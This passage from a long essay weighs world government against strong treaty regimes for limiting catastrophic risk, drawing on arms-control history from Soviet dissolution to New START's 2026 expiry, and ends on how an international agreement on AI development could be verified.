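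The Soviet Union is the only nuclear power that has broken up. In August 1991, officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms held him at his holiday home in Crimea for about three days. They cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December, leaving behind more than 25,000 nuclear warheads.

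Most of the Soviet nuclear weapons were in Russia, but there were also long-range weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. It could not fire them without the launch codes, which stayed in Moscow. Gorbachev passed control to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, when he resigned on 25 December 1991. Ukraine's government gained some authority over the troops who looked after the weapons, and with enough time its engineers might have found a way around the codes.

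By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia, without a nuclear war or a known theft of a warhead. This is the best evidence that a nuclear-armed union can break up safely. But Yeltsin, Russia's president, had wanted to end the union, so no central government was fighting to save it. The United States also pressed the new governments to give up the weapons and paid for much of the work of moving and dismantling them. If a world state broke up, no outside country could do the same. Peace between the former Soviet republics did not last, and Russia and Ukraine fought the deadliest war of 2025.

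Estimating the effect on total risk would require knowing how often a world state would break up, and three cases are too few to show that.

### Twenty times the incentive

A world government that stayed together would still have to want to prevent extinction. By Thorstad's comparison of population shares, it would have only about twenty times as much reason to do so as the United States has now. He was answering people who think that the risk is high today but will fall almost to nothing, and a fall that large would take a much bigger change than that. Twenty times the incentive also doesn't imply one-twentieth of the risk. A government that cares more about prevention will spend more on it, but how much this reduces the risk depends on what the money can buy.

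Suppose a system for detecting new diseases costs $30 billion and brings the world $300 billion in benefits, spread evenly over everyone. The United States, with 4.2% of the population, gains $12.6 billion, so a selfish American government would not build the system alone, though a world government would. But China has 17% of the world's people and gains $51 billion. If the United States pays $10 billion and China pays $20 billion, both gain more than they spend, without a world government.

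The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), opposes world government although he also dislikes nationalism and favours open borders. In a later version for the Cato Institute, he argues that a few major powers can deal with most global problems by agreement. Each is so large that the arrangement would probably collapse if it stopped contributing, so none can expect to benefit without contributing. These powers may honestly disagree about what to do, but the members of a world government may also disagree.

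This works well for greenhouse gases, most of which come from a few large economies, but less well when safety depends on every country. A country with 0.1% of the world's population has only a thousandth of a world government's incentive to prevent a pandemic, yet one careless laboratory there could start one.

Thorstad's comparison also leaves out rivalry between states, and Jebari and Adler replied that ending this rivalry would be the main gain. A government may build a new weapon that it knows puts everyone at greater risk, including its own citizens, because it fears that a rival will build it. Jebari and Adler add that the world spent $2.4 trillion on armed forces in 2023, and that a united world could use some of this money against other dangers.

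Their reply holds only if rivalry ends when the world unites. If Waltz was right, the former great powers would keep competing inside the world state for control of its army and weapons laboratories. The world state might then spend much of the $2.4 trillion on forces whose real purpose was to watch one another.

### Nobody left to learn from

Independent states also correct one another's mistakes. According to Somin, governments that compete for trade, investment and skilled workers have some reason to adopt better policies, and people can leave a badly run country. He thinks the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would have no foreign competitors and no successful neighbours to imitate, and its citizens would have nowhere else to go.

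Bostrom makes a similar point about a country that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other countries may overtake it, and their technology may eventually reach it. They may also invade. Invasion can remove a terrible government, but a world government would exist to prevent invasions, so losing this safeguard is not entirely a loss.

A world government would also be a single point of failure. How much this matters depends on how many governments have to make a mistake before there is a catastrophe. Suppose ten independent governments each have a 5% chance of making the same serious mistake, and a world government would have the same chance. If humanity is in danger only when all ten make it, for example by failing to store food before a global crop failure, the risk is less than one in a trillion, compared with 5% under a world government. But if one mistake is enough, as with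 the release of a deadly engineered virus, the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is about 40%, while the risk under a world government is still 5%.

Real governments copy one another and often share beliefs, so their mistakes are not independent, and in both cases the gap between ten governments and one is smaller than in the example. But the example shows why the two sides reach different answers. Somin worries mainly about bad policy and stagnation, where it helps to have other countries doing something else. Advocates of world government worry mainly about weapons and pathogens, where one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

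A federation could try to control the weapons while leaving most other policy to its members. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin doubts that such a division of power would last. He points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia gained power over time, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. He concedes that a world government might remove barriers to migration between its regions, so people could still leave a badly run one.

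The economist Robin Hanson worries more about a competent world government than a clumsy one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government might decay, commit civilisational suicide or stop people from colonising the universe. He thinks present forms of government are not capable of managing a whole world and that a world government built on them would probably not last long. But he thinks futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets help choose the policies, could be far more capable. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and keep its residents content might be very good at stopping rivals from emerging, even while its culture changed for the worse and its population shrank towards extinction.

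In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that governments used to be too weak to manage most of life, so people and organisations had to compete, and competition favoured cultures that worked. More capable governments could protect cultures that don't work. He expects some places to use this power badly, others to use it well, and the successful ones to win out in the long run. That process needs more than one place, and a world government with a bad goal could prevent it.

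Hanson's worry about a very capable government is speculative, since no country has adopted futarchy. His doubts about ordinary governments matter more to how much safety a world government would add to strong treaties. If an ordinary world government would soon collapse, it would not have time to do the slow damage he describes, but it would not provide lasting safety either.

*Singleton* suggests comparing a world state to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, one of the few societies with almost no outside competition. Japan had more than two centuries of nearly unbroken peace after 1638, but its military technology fell far behind, as the Japanese discovered when American warships arrived in 1853. A world state would face no foreign warships, but it might be just as poorly prepared for a new disease. The comparison is loose, and *Singleton* concedes that there has never been a large, isolated,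 modern democracy to study.

Somin also argues that a world government could make nuclear weapons more likely to be used, because no other state could threaten to retaliate. A tyrannical one might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. That could happen, but it seems to pose less risk of global catastrophe than the current situation does. A government that bombs its own territory destroys people and industry it wants to rule, so it would probably stop after a few bombs. A war between states with thousands of warheads could kill far more people.

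The legal scholar Craig Lerner, in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), fears even a well-intentioned world government. He thinks separate states are less likely to threaten humanity's future than a global sovereign with modern technology and "a crusading faith to save Mankind". Such a government might take a risk that no single state could impose on everyone, like a huge project to cool the climate. But a single state might attempt the same project without asking anyone.

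### The danger of getting there

Japan, Germany and Switzerland all unified after wars fought without nuclear weapons. Japan's long peace followed more than a century of civil war. Germany became one country in 1871, after Prussia had fought three wars in seven years. The Swiss civil war of 1847 was less severe, lasting less than a month and killing about a hundred people, and it led to a federal constitution the next year.

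Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be very dangerous while its opponents still have significant power. A nuclear state that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to use its weapons while it still had them. An attacker that tried to destroy those weapons first would have to find every submarine and hidden launcher. Bostrom also points out that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous. Governments that feared a growing world federation might attack it while they still could, even if it had no plans to conquer them.

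The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks no state could conquer the world, because oceans make it too hard to project military power to distant regions. Jebari and Adler answer that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber warfare have made distance less of an obstacle. They offer this as a reason to think the world could unite, but it is also worrying, because a government that thinks conquest is possible is more likely to attempt it.

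Unification by consent would be much safer, but at some point the great powers would have to hand over their weapons. Each would wonder whether the others had kept some back, and if negotiations broke down halfway, the race to rearm that Schelling feared could begin. Even without such a race, the first years of a new order may be dangerous. Fearon and Laitin found that civil wars broke out most often after major changes in the international system, and a world government would be a bigger change than any in the period they studied, 1945 to 1999. In the late 1940s, 4.6 civil wars began for every 100 country-years, compared with 1.92 over the whole period.

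A world government might also come too late. Jebari and Adler admit that Wendt is the only scholar of international relations who predicts when the world will unite, and he guesses it will take about 200 years. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high for two centuries, the chance of such a disaster before unification would be about 31%. A treaty regime that was less safe than a world government but could start a century earlier might well prevent more harm.

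The dangers of transition matter most when unification would add little safety to strong treaties. In the invented example at the start, the risk of catastrophe was 4% under strong treaties and 3% under unification. If the second figure left out a 2% chance that the attempt to unify would end in catastrophe, the true risk would be about 5%, and the treaties would be safer. The world might still be better off in the long run, because the risk of the transition comes only once while the benefit continues. With a gain of one percentage point a century, it would take about two centuries to make up for that risk.

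### Tyranny

A world government might also become a permanent tyranny. This danger is separate from war or extinction, since a tyranny could keep the peace and leave nearly everyone alive. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He puts the chance that this happens within a century at 37%, but the correct figure is 63%, because 37% is roughly the chance that democracy survives.

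Dictatorships do not always last. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states find it hard to choose loyal successors while free countries exist, because they must let future leaders see the outside world or fall behind their rivals. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. Somin guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50%. Many people might accept some danger of permanent tyranny if a world government reduced the risk of catastrophe by twenty percentage points more than strong treaties would. If the extra reduction were only one point, a much smaller danger could be reason enough to prefer the treaties.

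## How well treaties have restrained states

The less safety strong treaties would provide, the more a world government could add. No treaty regime has yet been strong in the sense used here, but states have signed arms agreements for more than a century, and the results give some idea of what to expect. A treaty can fail because nobody notices a violation, nobody punishes it, or a member leaves.

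### Why states keep inspectors out

Governments often refuse to limit their arms because they fear that the other side will cheat. A government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that governments seldom do so because inspections can also help an enemy attack them. An inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without making the inspected state easy to defeat.

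Their model has two states. One can arm in secret, while the other watches it and can respond by arming or going to war. To keep the first state from arming, the watcher offers it better terms in their disputes, and withdraws the offer if it detects a violation. Leaving out the cost of the secret programme, cheating does not pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices it if it hasn't succeeded yet. G is what success would be worth to the cheater, compared with getting caught. S is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, which depends on how much the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The cheater loses S if the watcher notices the programme or if the programme succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that success reveals the new weapon to everyone.

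Suppose G is three times S. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, the watcher needs at least a 22% chance of noticing it, and if the programme has a 20% chance, the watcher needs at least 50%. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 40% chance of noticing a programme would reveal so much about the state's defences that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states can still agree about the slower programme, using inspections with a 22% to 40% chance of noticing it. They can't agree about the faster one, because the inspections it requires would reveal enough to make the watcher attack.

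If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides in this model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The watcher would see a violation at once and respond as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. In the earlier calculation, no penalty could deter a state that expected a decisive advantage. A deal is possible here because the watcher offers concessions in return for compliance, and it must concede more when the other state could gain more by arming. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state can arm only modestly before the watcher can react. A technology that gave one side victory within days would break that assumption.

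### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors away even with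 no weapons to hide. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had them, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper reports were enough to follow their construction. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because it needed to keep secret how low its stocks of war material had run. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and feared that France would stop believing the promise if French inspectors saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

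Monitoring warships was less reliable than this suggests. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) describes widespread cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had said, and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. Japan had left the naval treaties before it began building *Yamato*, so the ship didn't violate them, but it shows how much a government could hide even about a battleship.

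The Cold War fits the model better. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without anyone's permission. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites couldn't reliably track. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections, but with much narrower access. American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

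Part of the Soviet objection to inspections turned out to be an excuse. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership came to believe that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Governments may often exaggerate how much inspectors would reveal. If so, political pressure at home could achieve some of what better sensors do. The 40% figure measures the size of the arms races in which the problem appeared, and Coe and Vaynman don't claim that the problem caused all that spending. They chose the three cases for their variety, so we can't infer from them how often the problem decides the outcome elsewhere.

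### Would a world government's inspectors see more?

A world government that commanded all major armed forces would remove part of this problem. A region without an army has few military secrets, so its officials would lose little by letting inspectors into a factory. If they refused, the government could send police, whereas inspectors under a treaty usually have to report the refusal and wait for other states to act.

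Saddam Hussein worried more about his own overthrow than about his army's secrets. A regional leader who feared arrest by the central government would also want to keep its inspectors out of the palace. The inspectors would report to whoever controlled the centre, so each region would worry about how that group might use the information. Unification therefore moves the problem from relations between states to relations between the regions and the centre. The danger is smaller if the regions trust the centre, but it grows if one faction captures the centre and gains the inspectors' information on every region.

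The problem would be worst while the world government was being set up, because the great powers would have to tell one another where their weapons were before they had all given them up.

Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the problem without a common government. An independent inspectorate could see everything but report only whether a state is complying. This works if both sides trust the inspectors to be honest and to keep spies out, but the United States undermined that trust in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors reduce the need to enter a country. Open societies are easier to watch from outside, so two democracies should find it easier to limit their arms than a democracy and a dictatorship would. As these tools improve, unification would add less to detection, at least for things as big as ships and missiles, though the tools would do little to find a small laboratory working on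 a virus.

### Keeping easy promises

States mostly keep their treaties. In the 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that treaties rarely need penalties. They thought most violations happened because a treaty was vague or a government lacked the means to comply, so other members should settle disputes and help governments comply instead of punishing them.

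Downs and colleagues replied that a high rate of compliance may only show that governments promised little. They illustrated this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member cuts the money for rehearsals, then attends concerts to see whether the music has suffered. She hears very few mistakes and decides that orchestras don't need to rehearse, but the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose what to promise, and few will spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect its members to break.

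To allow for this, Downs and colleagues consider a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if they both lower tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If a violator faces two periods of retaliation, the treaty can sustain a cut of only 5%. Even permanent retaliation can sustain at most about 37%. Both figures depend on the assumed payoffs and on governments valuing the next period at 95% of the current one, but deeper commitments need heavier penalties in any version of the example.

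Most Cold War arms treaties were shallow by this standard. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The next agreement, SALT II, required some cuts in launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 made much larger cuts, of about 30% in the launchers and bombers it covered and 40% in warheads. But the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, and Downs and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a surviving Soviet government would have done without the treaty. This doubt is weaker for the INF Treaty, which the two countries signed four years before the Soviet collapse, though Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending anyway.

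The good record of existing treaties is only weak evidence of whether a strong treaty regime would succeed or fail, because such a regime would require great powers to give up things they badly want. When trade obligations became much deeper, states also accepted stronger penalties. Under the old rules a government could block a ruling against itself, but under the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, the winner of a dispute could retaliate unless every member voted against it. From 2017, however, the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear cases, which allowed the losers of disputes to avoid a final ruling.

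Penalties also depend on someone being willing to impose them. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the naval limits, according to a history that Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about. Better inspections would have helped only if American leaders had been prepared to act on what they learned.

### What 224 studies found

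In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

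Some treaties may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour and to worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties to win diplomatic favour, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

They also looked at how drafters had tried to make members comply. Outside trade and finance, rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed promising. This seems to strongly support Hamilton's insistence on penalties.

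The evidence is much thinner for security, however. *More harm than good*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, says that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did, so the hopeful finding about enforcement outside trade rests on two environmental treaties. The sample therefore can't show whether penalties make a security treaty work.

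The review also covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out most of the important nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The human rights results may also be a poor guide to arms control. Other governments lose little when a state mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to retaliate, but forbidden missiles endanger a state's neighbours, who may respond whether or not the treaty requires it. Monitoring could therefore matter more in arms control than in human rights, even without a formal penalty.

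Treaties seemed to have smaller effects when more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because drafters weakened the terms to satisfy everyone. If so, a strong treaty regime may have to accept weaker rules to get near-universal membership. It might be better for the few states that matter most to agree on strict terms first and then press the others to accept them, which is roughly how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began.

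### Two treaties that probably worked

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons, never joined.

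The selection problem applies here as well, since countries with no interest in the bomb had no reason to stay out of the NPT. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reviews attempts to correct for this. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu went further by estimating how likely each country was to join, then comparing members with non-members with a similar estimated likelihood. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

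That is nearly a sixfold difference. Only a large hidden bias could reverse it, but such a bias is possible. Governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so no statistical model can fully account for their intentions. Few countries have ever tried to build one, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

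The treaty probably restrains a government most when that government inherits it. Leaders who decide they want a bomb after their predecessors have joined must either deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them reveals the plan to the world. This partly answers Wendt's worry about the state that changes its mind. The restraint works because the great powers agree on keeping the bomb from other states and can threaten those that try to get it. None of this would restrain the great powers themselves, which the treaty obliges only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

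The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a successful environmental treaty. Downs and colleagues doubted that it had changed much, because most of the early reductions came before ratification. They cited economists who argued that the treaty only formalized cuts polluters were willing to make anyway.

This was a fair criticism of the first version, which asked industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a common fund to help developing countries pay. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so holdouts risked losing their supply. Every country in the UN eventually joined. Cheap substitutes made this easier, and some countries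 would have switched to them without a treaty, but probably not all of them and not so fast.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the protocol, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Other countries had found the violation without sending inspectors into China, so Coe and Vaynman's dilemma never arose. It also helped that the violators were private companies of little value to the state. A government secretly making weapons would have been much harder to persuade to stop.

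### With inspectors and without

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, so signing required little change. The Soviet Union also signed, but at about the same time it began greatly expanding its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The work employed tens of thousands of people and continued for at least 17 years after the convention came into force in 1975.

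Other countries had some warning. When an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and said so publicly in 1980, but could do little about it. The convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. American and British experts visited several of the civilian laboratories in the early 1990s, but Russia never let them into the military ones.

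Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent most of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheater but would expose its research on defences against biological attack and its drug companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have revealed too much to be safe without revealing enough to prove compliance. The American position was partly self-serving, but the problem is real, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and a laboratory can clean it within hours.

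Under the INF Treaty, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended inspections to nearly the whole world. An international organisation in The Hague checks chemical factories and verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023. The treaty's effect may again have been smaller than it looks, because Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile.

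The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors were much better at checking what governments declared than at finding what they hid. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights four years later. In September 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared weapons. Six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in the English city of Salisbury with another nerve agent. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

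Inspections do not explain the whole difference between these treaties and the one on biological weapons. States accept inspections where they work well and reveal little, so the inspected treaties cover the easier cases. Missiles, for example, are big, countable objects made in a few factories. Still, during the same years and under the same leader, the Soviet Union carried out the INF Treaty under inspection and broke the uninspected biological weapons convention on a vast scale.

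A world government with the right to search any building would have had a better chance of finding Biopreparat, but an international authority with power over biology alone could have had the same right. Neither could have used it unless Soviet soldiers let the inspectors in.

### Leaving

Most arms treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, usually of three or six months, if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member decides for itself whether they have.

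North Korea is the only country that has withdrawn from the NPT. It joined in 1985, and inspectors began work in 1992. Within months they found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production the next year. That deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

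The inspectors had done their job, and North Korea's expulsion of them gave clear warning. Other states then had almost four years before the nuclear test, far longer than the breakout times that worry most critics of treaties. They held talks, but the Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until after the test. The United States was at war in Iraq, China didn't want its neighbour to collapse, and North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Enforcement failed, and even a world government might have hesitated if a region had been threatening to destroy a city of ten million people.

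The United States lawfully withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, giving six months' notice in December 2001. The treaty strictly limited missile defences because each side feared that the other might attack first if it thought it could shoot down the missiles fired in return. The American government said it needed defences against countries like North Korea. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. The two countries had signed a much looser treaty on warheads weeks earlier.

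No crisis followed the American withdrawal, partly because the United States built only a few dozen interceptors for long-range missiles over the next 15 years, far too few to stop a Russian attack. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. The consequences of leaving came slowly, after other politicians had taken office, which makes them a weak deterrent to a government considering withdrawal.

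The end of the INF Treaty began with a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its terms provided, because the banned missiles were gone and the negotiators thought 13 years of checking would be enough. The United States tried for several years to bring Russia back into compliance, then left the treaty in August 2019. US officials also complained that the treaty limited the United States in Asia, where China was free to build such missiles. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles.

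In all three cases a state left because it expected to do better outside, and no one could impose a loss large enough to change its mind. Hardly anyone tried when the state was a great power, though great powers are the states whose exit would matter most under a strong treaty regime. Such a regime could punish withdrawal as well as cheating, but the penalty would need support from governments that also want to stay free to leave. Limiting what a departing state can do quickly would be safer to rely on. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it could not build an effective missile defense for many years, so other states had time to adjust. They might not have that time if a state left a treaty on a faster technology.

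### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

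Putin had offered to keep observing New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Donald Trump declined and said he would pursue a new format that included China, which is rapidly expanding its arsenal. Two days after the treaty ended, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

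If there was such a deal, it led to nothing before the six months were up. The Russian daily Kommersant marked the half-year on 5 August with *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in which a source said that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything further. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and warned that they would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

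New START has been replaced by an agreement to hold talks. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, in the first summit of its kind. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also set no timetable, and Putin said that it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

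China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement before the meeting, which was the one mildly encouraging sign. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. He called this "a hard thing", although he also thought a country needed only about ten.

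Meanwhile, both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to do this quickly and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons, as Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported for Russian state television. The ambassador had an interest in blaming Washington. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors could check this on site under New START. Without those inspections, each side has to estimate the other's warheads, and cautious planners will tend to overestimate.

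## Whether an agreement on advanced AI could be verified and enforced

A satellite can find a large data centre as easily as a missile silo, but it can't show whether the chips inside are running an existing model or training a more dangerous one. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to tell the difference while the technology kept changing.

### What an agreement could limit

States could limit the chips that AI needs, the training of new models, research into better methods, or the ways people use finished models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, and its size is usually measured in arithmetic operations. Someone who has the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

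Chips are the easiest of these to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories making the newest AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

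Software is much harder to control. A model's weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. A better training method may fit in a short paper, and nobody can confiscate it from people who have read it.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control rarely succeeds when civilian and military versions look alike and both are in wide use. States have failed to agree on limits for almost every technology of this kind, including drones and cyber weapons. AI software fits this description well. A limit on large training runs partly avoids the problem because it applies to every large run, so inspectors need not decide whether a model is civilian. But inspectors would have to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, so checking compliance would still conflict with protecting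 those secrets.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons coming from a missile, which experts can check against an agreed standard. Inspectors could also count chips and operations, but those counts show how large a model is and only roughly how dangerous it is. Two countries could therefore prove that they had kept every limit without knowing whether the limits were low enough to prevent harm.

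### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that together should show that declared data centres did what their owners reported and that nobody used undeclared ones. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions don't extend to small projects.

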